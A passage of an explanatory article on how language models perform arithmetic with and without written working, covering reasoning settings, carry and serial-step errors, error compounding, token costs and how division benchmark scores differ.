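The 16-token cutoff would be too low for some bare arithmetic. In a model that writes one character per token, the 15-digit answer to 70 ÷ 61, 1.14754098360656, takes 16 tokens before counting the box, so the rule above would class the reply as long although it contains no working. A similar problem arose on HotpotQA, one of the other two test sets, whose answers are often long names. Reply length there no longer indicated reasoning, and the correction did not help.

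All of these measurements come from word problems, competition questions and general knowledge, so they don't measure how often models write unrequested working for a bare expression. That probably depends on the expression. Ariel and colleagues rated each question's difficulty by how often the other models' forced answers to it were wrong. For every 10 points of difficulty, the odds that a model asked for only the answer would give a long response rose by 11%. If arithmetic follows the same pattern, a model will usually answer 78 × 64 directly when asked to, but will be more likely to write steps for a long string of operations, where the working matters most.

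### Models that always reason

The full experiment was possible on Qwen4-Max because Alibaba lets testers switch off its reasoning and write the start of its reply. The leading American models are harder to test. To get a direct answer, a tester can switch off the reasoning mode, ask for the answer alone, write the start of the reply, or cut the reply short. None of these methods works reliably on Claude Fable 5.2.

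As the opening section mentioned, switching the mode off returns an error, and asking for the answer alone fails at most effort settings. These settings control how much work the model puts into a reply. Writing the start of the model's reply for it also returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Cutting the reply short fails because hidden reasoning counts toward the token limit. With a small limit, the model can use all its tokens on reasoning and return no answer, which a scoring program would probably mark as wrong.

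The guide also notes that the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, usually followed an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating." The same prompt can therefore produce direct answers from one version and hidden working from the next. If accuracy rose between the two, a tester who saw only the visible replies could wrongly attribute the gain to better mental arithmetic.

Smaller and cheaper models are more likely to let users turn reasoning off. Anthropic allows this on Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that removes the reasoning before the answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as accepting a reasoning effort of "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar split among the Gemini 3 models, which came before Gemini 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot turn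 its reasoning off, and the "minimal" setting on the smaller models makes reasoning unlikely but does not rule it out. The gain from written working is therefore easiest to measure on models below the top tier, and it may not carry over to the strongest ones.

Testers can detect hidden working even when they can't prevent it. Google reports the number of reasoning tokens separately from the tokens in the reply, and a count of long answers should include them, because a reply of "62,238" may have hundreds of reasoning tokens behind it. When a Claude model skips its reasoning, the reply has no reasoning block. Using only those replies to measure direct answers would overstate their accuracy, because Anthropic describes the model as skipping reasoning on simple requests, so the sample would consist mostly of easy sums.

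## Why do direct answers go wrong on long expressions and long numbers?

The value of (47 × 86 − 1,219) × 13 is 36,699. On paper, most people would multiply 47 by 86 to get 4,042, subtract 1,219 to get 2,823, and multiply that by 13. A model that answers directly has to write the 3 of 36,699 first, so it has to do all three operations, at least roughly, in the pass that produces that digit. It never writes down 4,042 or 2,823, so it can't copy them when it produces the later digits.

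A rough estimate gives the first two digits of this answer, since 4,000 − 1,200 is 2,800 and 2,800 × 13 is 36,400. The third digit needs a more precise calculation, because a bracket of 2,824 instead of 2,823 would give 36,712. A model that writes three digits per token needs the third digit in its first pass, when it writes 366, which is right only if the bracket is between 2,816 and 2,823. With other numbers, even the first digit needs exact working: (47 × 86 − 965) × 13 is 40,001, but (47 × 86 − 966) × 13 is 39,988.

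### Steps that have to wait for each other

In each pass, a model runs through a fixed number of layers, which are successive stages of computation. The subtraction needs the product, and the last multiplication needs the result of the subtraction, so each operation uses some of the layers. If the model writes 4,042 into the text, it can use all its layers for the next operation in a new pass.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes parallel tasks, whose parts a model can compute side by side, from serial tasks, in which each step needs the previous result. A single pass can in principle solve a parallel task perfectly, but its accuracy on a serial task has a ceiling, and no training method can compress the serial steps into a few tokens.

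An experiment in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) shows how quickly accuracy falls as calculations get longer. The prompt listed one-line Python functions and asked 11 open models for the value of a chain of nested calls, in which each function needs the result of the one inside it. The models could write at most eight tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps. Their accuracy ranged from 88% to 100% with one call, but was at most 52% with four calls and at most 15% with eight.

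The researchers then asked for one level of the chain at a time and passed each result on to the next request. For the eight Qwen, Phi and Mistral models, accuracy on chains of eight rose from 1–15% to 43–99%. The change hardly helped the three OLMo 2 models. The model also has to find the right function in the list, so the test isn't pure arithmetic, but the chain has the same structure as a long expression with brackets.

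### Which digits of a product are hard

A single multiplication has a similar problem, because carries make the digits of the product depend on each other. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) writes out this dependence. Counted from the right, the digits of the two numbers are *a*₀, *a*₁, … and *b*₀, *b*₁, …. Column *k* of the product adds up every partial product *aᵢbⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*, plus the carry from the column to its right. Digit *k* of the product is the last digit of that total, and the rest carries over to the left. Digit *k* therefore depends on every partial product with *i* + *j* ≤ *k*.

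For 47 × 86, column 0 is 7 × 6 = 42, so the model should write 2 and carry 4. Column 1 is 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80, plus 4 makes 84, so the digit is 4 and the carry is 8. Column 2 is 4 × 8 = 32, plus 8 makes 40, and the product is 4,042. Without the carry of 8, the answer would start with a 3. The last digit depends only on 7 × 6. The last digit of the whole expression at the start of this section also depends only on the last digits of its numbers, which give (7 × 6 − 9) × 3 = 99, and 36,699 ends in 9.

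*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) found that the first digit of a product was easier than the last for two versions of Llama 2 and for Mistral-7B, all small open models from 2023. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the reasoning above. Each prompt contained two solved multiplications and a new one, with no working shown. The researchers ran each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much probability the model gave to the correct digit.

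For 592 × 392 = 232,064, both Llama 2 models gave the leading 2 a high probability. They ended the number with the correct 4 in only about 20% of samples, although the last digit depends only on 2 × 2, and most often they stopped after five digits instead of six. On products of two five-digit numbers, the larger Llama model gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit 0.13, barely better than a random guess. For Mistral-7B, these probabilities were 0.99 and 0.22. The averages come from only ten problems of each size.

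Gambardella and colleagues think the models find the first digit by rounding, since 600 × 400 = 240,000 also starts with a 2. That seems likely, and it explains why the first digit of a direct answer is a poor guide to the rest. It is more puzzling that supplying all the earlier digits correctly in the prompt raised the probability of the right last digit from 0.13 to 0.43 for Llama and from 0.22 to 0.55 for Mistral, since calculating the last digit doesn't require the earlier ones. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state reflects whether the number so far is wrong, and that a model that has made an error tends to make more. A simpler explanation is that the models failed to track how long the number should be, which would fit the answers that stopped one digit early.

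Larger models soon got the last digit right too. ChatGPT's answer to 71786 × 21638, described earlier, was right at both ends and mostly wrong in the middle, as one would expect from a model that estimates the first digits and calculates the last ones. An estimate isn't precise enough to give the middle digits, and calculating them takes many partial products and carries. Multiplying two five-digit numbers involves 25 partial products, compared with nine for two three-digit numbers.

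### Carries in addition

Carries in addition move from right to left, while a model writes from left to right. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digit is 3, or 4 if the tens column produces a carry. The tens add up to 9, which produces a carry only if the units do. The units add up to 12, so the answer is 402, but a model has to look two columns ahead to know that the first digit is 4.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, look only one column ahead when adding. Both models did well on the first digit when the next column determined the carry, but struggled when that column's digits added up to 9, leaving the carry to depend on columns further right. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the answer's digits from the models' internal states. While the models were writing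 the hundreds digit, it could identify the units digit less than 24% of the time.

They calculated that looking one column ahead should give the right first digit in 97.4% of sums, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But this calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, the next column adds up to 9 one time in ten, and guessing at random in those cases gives about 95% accuracy. Mistral scored close to that when the prompt contained no solved example, but Gemma did better, so it probably gets some of the hard cases right by other means.

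The rule fails more often when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and nine of the 37 possible column sums leave the carry uncertain. Baeumel and colleagues tested sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers and found that accuracy dropped steeply as the count rose, even for Llama 3 8B, which writes a three-digit answer in one token.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

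*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, Google, February 2026) tested much longer numbers on larger models. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The researchers drew 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, so each model was given 10,000 sums. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. A reply counted as correct if it contained the exact sum, with or without commas, even if it also contained other numbers.

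As the numbers got longer, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model without code, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Most wrong answers fell into two groups.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number by one place gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The researchers counted a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum produced by shifting one number by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

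A model makes a close-carry error when it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Writing 302 for 147 + 255 would be a close-carry error, because the tens column adds up to 10 (4 + 5 plus a carry of 1) and the model didn't carry to the hundreds. The researchers looked only at the leftmost wrong digit, where the model first went wrong.

Together, these two errors account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and between 55.6% and 77.5% of each remaining model's. Claude's were mostly close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced answers that were far too long, sometimes by thousands of digits.

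Misalignment seems to be linked to how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Like GPT-4, it groups digits in threes from the left, so a 51-digit number fills 17 tokens exactly, while a 50-digit number ends with a group of two. Misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same three-digit pattern, and the most common shift was three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read one digit per token, showed no such pattern and usually shifted by one place. However, they made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens aren't simply worse.

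Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better than the others, because it usually computed the sum with a short Python script. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't run any code or because it copied the result incorrectly.

### Did these models really answer directly?

The prompt asked for just the answer, but Bie and colleagues do not report the reasoning settings they used. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 have no reasoning mode, and Claude Opus 4.1 uses its mode only when a request turns it on. In tests by Kreitner and colleagues (*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*), Gemini 2.5 Flash could run without reasoning, but the lowest setting for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was "minimal". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore have written hidden working before many of their answers, and may have made their errors despite it. The results for GPT-4o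 and Gemma 3 are better evidence about direct answers.

Newer models that reason no longer have trouble at these lengths. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon 20 sums each at 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 digits on 31 October 2026, with reasoning set to high. All three got every sum of up to 100 digits right, as well as every product of numbers with up to 20 digits. At 1,000 digits, GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 right, Claude 17 and Gemini 9. Gemini mostly failed because it ran out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong answers looked just like its correct ones.

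Mohsenvand also built a system that breaks calculations into easy steps. A model with 0.8 billion parameters sees only three cells of a written calculation at a time, such as two digits and a carry, and a conventional program records its output and moves to the next cells. There are only 2,446 such views. The model got 12 of them right before special training and all of them right afterwards. The trained system then solved all 220 problems in the comparison, three more than GPT-6.1 Sol, and the length of the number no longer affected its accuracy.

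### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets every ordinary column right and makes an error in each close-carry column with probability *p*, independently of the others. A sum with *n* close carries is then correct with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

We can estimate *n* from a column of two random digits in a long sum. The digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases, and to 8 and 10 in 9% each. About half of all columns also receive a carry from the right, so the total is 9 in ½ × 10% + ½ × 9% = 9.5% of columns, and 10 equally often. That makes 0.19 close carries per column, in line with the figure of about 20% that Bie and colleagues give.

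A sum of two 50-digit numbers has about 9.5 close carries. If a model got each one wrong with probability *p* = 0.02, a made-up value for illustration, it would get about 0.98^9.5 = 82.5% of these sums right. With the same error rate per close carry, it would get 96% right at 10 digits and 68% at 100 digits.

Bie and colleagues tested the formula on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They set *p* to match each model's error rate and counted how many close carries the model got right before its first error. The results were often close to what independent errors would produce, and Gemma 3 27B's matched best. Several models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry.

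Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three repetitive tasks, one of which was adding long integers. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for short inputs and then collapsed around a certain length. If the errors in each step were independent, with a fixed rate, accuracy would instead fall exponentially with length. The data ruled this out for all 19 combinations of model and task.

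The two results could both be true if *p* is the same for all close carries in one sum but larger in longer sums. The formula would then not reliably predict accuracy at 100 digits from errors measured at 20. Bie and colleagues fixed the number of close carries, so they tested whether errors are independent within sums of roughly the same length. Hou and colleagues varied the length, and the error rate per step seemed to rise with it. They also counted every kind of mistake, including misalignment, which ruins the whole sum at once. Their prompts each contained ten problems, so the models had to write ten times as many digits per reply.

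### How far models get without working

The best recent measurements of direct answers come from Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Without working, most of the models they tested solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but five-digit multiplication is beyond frontier models. Their main test therefore used 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers. They also used 1,000 nested expressions with five to seven operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication, whole-number division and remainders) on numbers from −99 to 99.

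The testers put ten solved examples in the prompt, asked for only a number, and turned reasoning off. Where the provider allowed it, they also started the reply with "Answer:". The table gives the results.

| Model | Tester started the reply | Nested expressions | Four-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | no | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 51.0% | 96.0% |
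| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 45.8% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | yes | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 31.5% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | yes | 23.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | no | 23.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | yes | 18.9% | 99.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | yes | 13.6% | 77.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | yes | 12.4% | 31.5% |
| GLM-5 | yes | 11.9% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 11.0% | 69.6% |

Twelve of the 13 models did better on the products than on the nested expressions, although each operation in an expression is much easier than a four-digit multiplication. Qwen3.5-397B got almost every product right but fewer than one in five expressions. This fits the distinction between parallel and serial tasks. A model can compute the 16 partial products of a four-digit multiplication in parallel, but the operations in a nested expression depend on earlier results. Models may also have seen more multiplications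 than nested expressions in training.

GPT-5.5 is the exception, and its scores are harder to interpret. The testers couldn't start its reply for it, so it could write out its working, and they discarded any replies that did. Discarding replies can inflate a score if the remaining questions are easier. This probably affected Claude Opus 4.6, whose margin of error suggests that only about 400 of the 1,000 expressions counted. GPT-5.5's margin fits a sample of nearly all 1,000, so discarded replies can't explain its score. Either it can do these calculations without writing out its working, a huge improvement on GPT-5.2, or it did hidden reasoning despite the setting.

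The other figures are also less reliable than they look, because the testers used the models through an outside service and did not control how it ran them. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it got 0.9% of the expressions right instead of 18.9%, and 90.6% of the products instead of 99.3%. Without the ten solved examples, it got none of the products right. A low score for a direct answer may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model's arithmetic.

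Repeating the problem or adding meaningless tokens before the answer can also make direct answers more accurate. On the nested expressions, adding a count from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0%. According to *Ceiling of a Task*, such tokens give a model more room for parallel computation but no additional depth, so they shouldn't remove the limit on serial tasks.

Models can now do longer tasks without written working than they used to. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, answer 43 sets of questions this way. They estimated how long a human would need for the tasks that a model gets right half the time. That time has doubled about once a year since 2019 and reached roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. The questions cover coding, knowledge and many other subjects,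 and the human times assume a calculator, so the trend does not measure arithmetic.

### Wrong answers from models that can do better

A model that gets a direct answer wrong may still be able to solve the problem in another format. Mehrafarin and Konstas (November 2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* by changing the internal state of two small models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before they answered.

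The researchers first had the model solve a question with written working and saved its hidden state, the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next, at every token. Then they asked the same question with an instruction to give only the answer, and replaced the last hidden state of the prompt with one of the saved states. Some of the saved states led to the correct answer and others didn't. The researchers averaged each group and subtracted half of the incorrect group's average from the correct group's average to get a direction for that question. They then ran the answer-only prompt again and rotated its last hidden state to point in this direction, without changing the state's size or any of the model's parameters.

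Across 25 tasks, from arithmetic to film recommendations, this single change raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 46% to 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. Full written working gave 69% and 77%, and used about ten times as many tokens. The change also worked on most questions that the models had got wrong both with and without working.

On Multistep Arithmetic, a task made up of expressions with several operations, LLaMA got only 0.4% right with direct answers and 66% with written working. With the rotated state it did better than with written working, but it no longer answered directly. It wrote 55 tokens on average, compared with 140 for the full working. In one example, it reached the correct answer, 48, in four short lines, where the direct answer had been −40 and the full working had led to 80. On GSM8K, it wrote 39 tokens instead of 179. So on arithmetic, the change mostly got the model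 to write brief working despite the instruction, and these results don't show that one pass is enough for a long expression.

The method also relies on the correct answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried many saved states for each question and sorted them by whether they led to the right result. The direction may therefore contain part of the solution, especially when the saved states come from the end of the working, where the model has already done the calculation. A direction averaged over all questions of a task left accuracy at 46% for LLaMA and 50% for Qwen, no better than the direct answers. Predicting the direction from the prompt alone didn't help either, so the method can't yet improve answers to new questions. But LLaMA had the skills for most of these expressions, since it got 66% right with written working, and it scored 0.4% because it had to answer at once.

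## How much does written working improve multiplication and division?

Written working can help a model that gets most long multiplications and divisions wrong to get most of them right. The clearest evidence comes from Kreitner and colleagues, who changed only the reasoning setting. Their prompt banned visible steps and required 15 digits, but it stayed the same throughout, so those instructions can't explain the difference in accuracy. GPT-5 got 6.6% of divisions right at its lowest reasoning setting and 91.4% at its highest. Other models improved much less, and every model used thousands of extra tokens per problem.

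### Eight models, with and without reasoning

The eight models date from 2025 and are now well behind the best. Five ran twice, with reasoning at its maximum and with reasoning off or at its minimum. GPT OSS 120B ran only with reasoning, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick ran only without it.

Each task had 500 problems. The numbers ranged from tiny fractions to nearly 10¹⁵ and had up to 15 significant digits. For multiplication, the researchers first randomly chose the total number of significant digits in the two numbers, from 2 to more than 30, with every total equally likely. About a quarter of the multiplications therefore had fewer than ten digits in total, like a four-digit number times a five-digit one. For division, they chose the divisor and the quotient in a similar way and multiplied them to get the dividend. As a result, many quotients end after a few digits, unlike 70 ÷ 61, whose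 decimals never end.

The table gives exact match on 15 significant digits. The first figure in each cell is for little or no reasoning and the second for maximal reasoning.

| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% → 98.4% | 14.2% → 97.8% | 6.6% → 91.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% → 92.4% | 20.2% → 63.6% | 16.4% → 54.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% → 92.0% | 18.2% → 64.2% | 15.6% → 47.0% |
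| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% → 91.0% | 20.6% → 42.2% | 21.8% → 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% → 84.0% | 13.6% → 27.8% | 17.4% → 31.6% |
| GPT OSS 120B | not run → 89.4% | not run → 87.2% | not run → 45.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 70.2% → not run | 23.2% → not run | 21.0% → not run |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.0% → not run | 15.6% → not run | 13.6% → not run |

Across the five models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 18 points on addition, 42 on multiplication and 39 on division. Addition gained less partly because it had less room to improve. The smallest gain for any one model, 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition, is about four standard errors, so chance doesn't explain any of the gains.

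GPT-5 had the lowest division score without reasoning and by far the highest with reasoning, so a model's accuracy on direct answers does not reliably predict its accuracy with working.

The low settings did not always produce direct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowest setting still allowed 128 reasoning tokens, and the model averaged about 100 tokens per division. Kimi K2 averaged 13 tokens per division but 78 per multiplication, so it evidently wrote out some of the multiplications despite the ban. These two models also had the highest multiplication scores without full reasoning. GPT-5 averaged 22 tokens per division, which is barely enough for the answer and its formatting, so its gain is a cleaner measure of the difference between no working and a lot of it.

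The commercial models could also have used a calculator without showing it. The prompt forbade, in capital letters, the use of calculators, Python and Wolfram Alpha, and the reasoning looked like hand calculation. Kreitner and colleagues could not check this, so they treat these models' scores as upper bounds.

### The price in tokens

With maximal reasoning, GPT-5 used 16,165 tokens per division, more than 700 times as many as without it. That was about 19,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 22 tokens to 15,390, but its accuracy rose by only 14 percentage points, so it used about 108,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer.

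| Model, maximal reasoning | Tokens per multiplication | Multiplications right | Tokens per division | Divisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 1,820 | 87.2% | 3,133 | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 5,789 | 64.2% | 8,161 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 6,921 | 63.6% | 9,079 | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11,901 | 42.2% | 11,462 | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13,698 | 27.8% | 15,390 | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 | 8,749 | 97.8% | 16,165 | 91.4% |

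Extra working greatly improves a single model's accuracy, but the length of the working is a poor guide to its quality when comparing different models. On multiplication, GPT OSS 120B used about an eighth as many tokens as Gemini 2.5 Flash and was right three times as often. A long reply may reflect a careful check, or a model that has lost track of the calculation and keeps starting again.

### Long division, one digit at a time

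Long division, as in the earlier example of 70 ÷ 61, repeats one short step. Write *r* for the number to divide at the current step, *b* for the divisor, and *q* for the next digit of the answer, which is the largest digit for which *q* × *b* is no bigger than *r*. Then

next *r* = 10 × (*r* − *q* × *b*)

For 22 ÷ 17 = 1.294117…, the first seven steps are as follows.

| Step | Number to divide | Quotient digit | Remainder |
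|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 160 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 70 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 30 | 1 | 13 |
| 7 | 130 | 7 | 11 |

Each step produces one digit, and rounding takes one extra step. Two decimal places take four steps, because the third decimal digit, 4, is needed to round the answer to 1.29. Five decimal places take all seven steps and give 1.29412. Fifteen significant digits take 16 steps.

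Long division is a serial task because each step needs the previous remainder. Whether a wrong remainder makes the final answer wrong depends on how many digits the user wants. If a model writes 6 instead of 7 as the remainder in step 3, it gets 1.2935… instead of 1.2941…. This answer is still right when rounded to two or three decimal places, but wrong when rounded to four or more.

The order of the steps in division suits a language model, because division starts from the left, where writing starts. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) tested this on small models and found that training them to write the answer's digits in reverse helped with multiplication but hurt division. Division was still hard for them, and one model's accuracy fell from 57.2% with three-digit dividends to 21.6% with four digits and 19.1% with five.

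Finding a quotient digit is easy when the divisor is 17 but takes some trial and error when it is larger. Mohsenvand's system, which splits calculations into very small steps, uses a standard method that estimates the digit from the leading digits and lowers it if it is too big. To divide 4,100 by 59, the system first divides 410 by 59. It estimates the digit as 41 ÷ 5, or 8, but 8 × 59 = 472 is too big, and so is 7 × 59 = 413. The third attempt, 6 × 59 = 354, fits. A typical division to ten decimal places, with a dividend under 1,000 and a divisor under 100, took the system 90 small steps. Sums and differences of numbers with up to 20 digits typically took 19.

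The work within each step also grows with the divisor. With a 15-digit divisor, each *q* × *b* takes 15 single-digit multiplications with carries, followed by a subtraction across about 15 columns. Sixteen such steps require 240 single-digit multiplications and about as many column subtractions. If a model wrote only the quotient digit, the product and the remainder at each step, the division would take a few hundred tokens. GPT-5's average of 16,165 tokens suggests that it used much smaller steps, checked its results, or repeated the calculation.

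A model can also divide accurately without long working. Kreitner and colleagues trained a model with 117 million parameters on BitTokens, their new way of writing numbers. Each number is a single token that carries the 64 bits a computer would use to store it. On the same kinds of problem, the model got 97.8% of multiplications and 98.2% of divisions exactly right without any working, which is better than GPT-5 on division. An otherwise similar model that wrote one digit per token got 78.4% and 51.4%.

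The division result depends heavily on ordinary code, which also gives the model the bits of each number's reciprocal. To divide 22 by 17, the model can multiply 22 by 1/17, and the code has already done the hardest part by computing 1/17. Without the reciprocals, the model's score for correct digits on division fell from 99.5% to 35.1%. The model has no such help with multiplication, so that result is better evidence that a single pass can do more arithmetic than today's commercial models manage. Nobody seems to have shown yet that the method works in a large general-purpose model.

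### Why written working still fails

Small error rates compound over written steps, as they do over the close carries in a long sum. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step calculation has a 61% chance of being right (0.99⁵⁰). The chance falls to 10% with 225 steps, the number of digit products in a multiplication of two 15-digit numbers. At 99.9% per step, these chances rise to 95% and 80%. A small improvement in the steps therefore makes a big difference to long problems, which may be why GPT-5 did much better than the other models on multiplication and division but only a little better on addition.

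*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why accuracy falls as products get longer. It measures difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 has a difficulty of 4 × 4 = 16. Across the fitted models, this measure explained between a third and two thirds of the variation in whether an answer was right. GPT-5.4's predicted accuracy on typed problems fell to 50% at a difficulty of about 69. For numbers without zeros, multiplying two four-digit numbers has a difficulty of 64, and multiplying two five-digit numbers has a difficulty of 100.

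The formula assumes that a model never notices its mistakes, which is too pessimistic for the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made no mistakes on Mohsenvand's 20 products of two 20-digit numbers, which involve 8,000 digit products. A model that made one uncorrected error per 1,000 digit products would get all 20 right only about 0.03% of the time. These models must either make errors very rarely or catch most of those they make.

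Written working helps only if each step is small enough for the model to do in the few tokens it writes for that step. Kasliwal trained very small models, with about 10.6 million parameters outside their vocabulary tables, to write their working in fixed formats. For 983 × 43, one model correctly wrote the six partial products, 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then had to add all six at once and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format could require a sum of up to nine terms in one step, and Kasliwal concludes that this was too much for a model with six layers. The best version got only 11.2% of multiplications right.

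The proposed remedy is to keep a running total (36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700, then 38,700 + 3,200 = 41,900, and so on up to 42,269). This is sensible but untested, and the models would also need practice with longer additions, because they had trained on sums of up to three digits and got none of the 486 four-digit sums right.

In the same study, division improved when the model worked out the quotient one digit at a time instead of guessing large chunks of it. For 3024 ÷ 6, it wrote that 6 goes into 30 five times, into 2 zero times with 2 left over, and into 24 four times, giving 504. On a small test of 25 divisions, accuracy rose from 4% to 56%, although the order of the training material also changed. The model got 86.7% right on 300 new problems with one-digit divisors, but 9.4% with two-digit divisors. The format was the same, but each step required a multiple of a two-digit number, which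 wasn't in the multiplication table the model had practised.

Larger models make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 in columns. It got both partial products right, 558 and 4,340, but wrote their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further training, the model wrote the correct sum. ChatGPT made a similar error in MATH 401, but the step it failed to break up was the multiplication of 46 by 1,353.

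A model can also run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Mohsenvand allowed 32,768 tokens per reply, including reasoning. On products of two 20-digit numbers, the open model GLM-5.3 got 2 of 20 right and ran out of tokens on the other 18. Mistral-Large-4 got 7 right and ran out on 13. Gemma 4 31B finished every reply but got 15 wrong. A higher limit might let GLM and Mistral get many more products right, but it wouldn't help Gemma.

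The smallest model in the comparison, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did worse with working than without. It got 15 of 20 products of two-digit numbers right without its reasoning mode and 3 with it, because the other 17 replies hit the token limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have had the same problem in the test by Kreitner and colleagues. It used an average of 15,390 tokens per division from a reasoning budget of 24,576, so many replies could have used the whole budget.

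### What a division score depends on

GPT-4 got every division in MATH 401 right in 2023. Two years later, GPT-5 scored 6.6% without reasoning in the test by Kreitner and colleagues. Despite these scores, GPT-4 was almost certainly not far better at division than GPT-5.

The two tests require very different amounts of arithmetic. MATH 401 divides whole numbers up to 100 and accepts an error of 0.001, so 70 ÷ 61 takes four steps of long division with a two-digit divisor. Models also have many chances to see such divisions in their training data. The later test uses divisors of up to 15 digits and can require 15 correct digits, which takes 16 much larger steps. To compare division scores, a reader needs to know the length of the divisor, the number of correct digits needed and the tolerance. Divisor length alone can change the result almost completely, as Kasliwal's scores of 86.7% and 9.4%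 show.

Exact match also hides how close the wrong answers were. On the second score that Kreitner and colleagues published, for the share of correct digits, a perfect answer gets 100%, so the average for wrong answers follows from the two figures. For GPT-5's divisions without reasoning, it is

(29.5 − 6.6) ÷ (100 − 6.6) = 24.5%

or between three and four correct digits. For the other four models that ran both ways, wrong divisions without full reasoning averaged between four and six correct digits. Wrong divisions by GPT OSS 120B, with reasoning, averaged nine or ten.

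These are averages, so some answers were much worse, but many would still be accurate enough for someone who needs a price or a percentage to three significant digits. If three or four digits are enough, a direct answer is right more often than the scores in the table suggest, so working improves accuracy most when the user needs many digits.

The same calculation helps explain GPT-5's results on standard deviations, which require a mean, several squares, another division and a square root. With maximal reasoning, GPT-5 used 19,709 tokens per problem and got only 34.4% right. Its wrong answers still had about nine correct digits on average. A wrong formula would usually make the first or second digit wrong, so GPT-5 mostly seems to have used the right method and lost accuracy during the calculation.

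### Newer models

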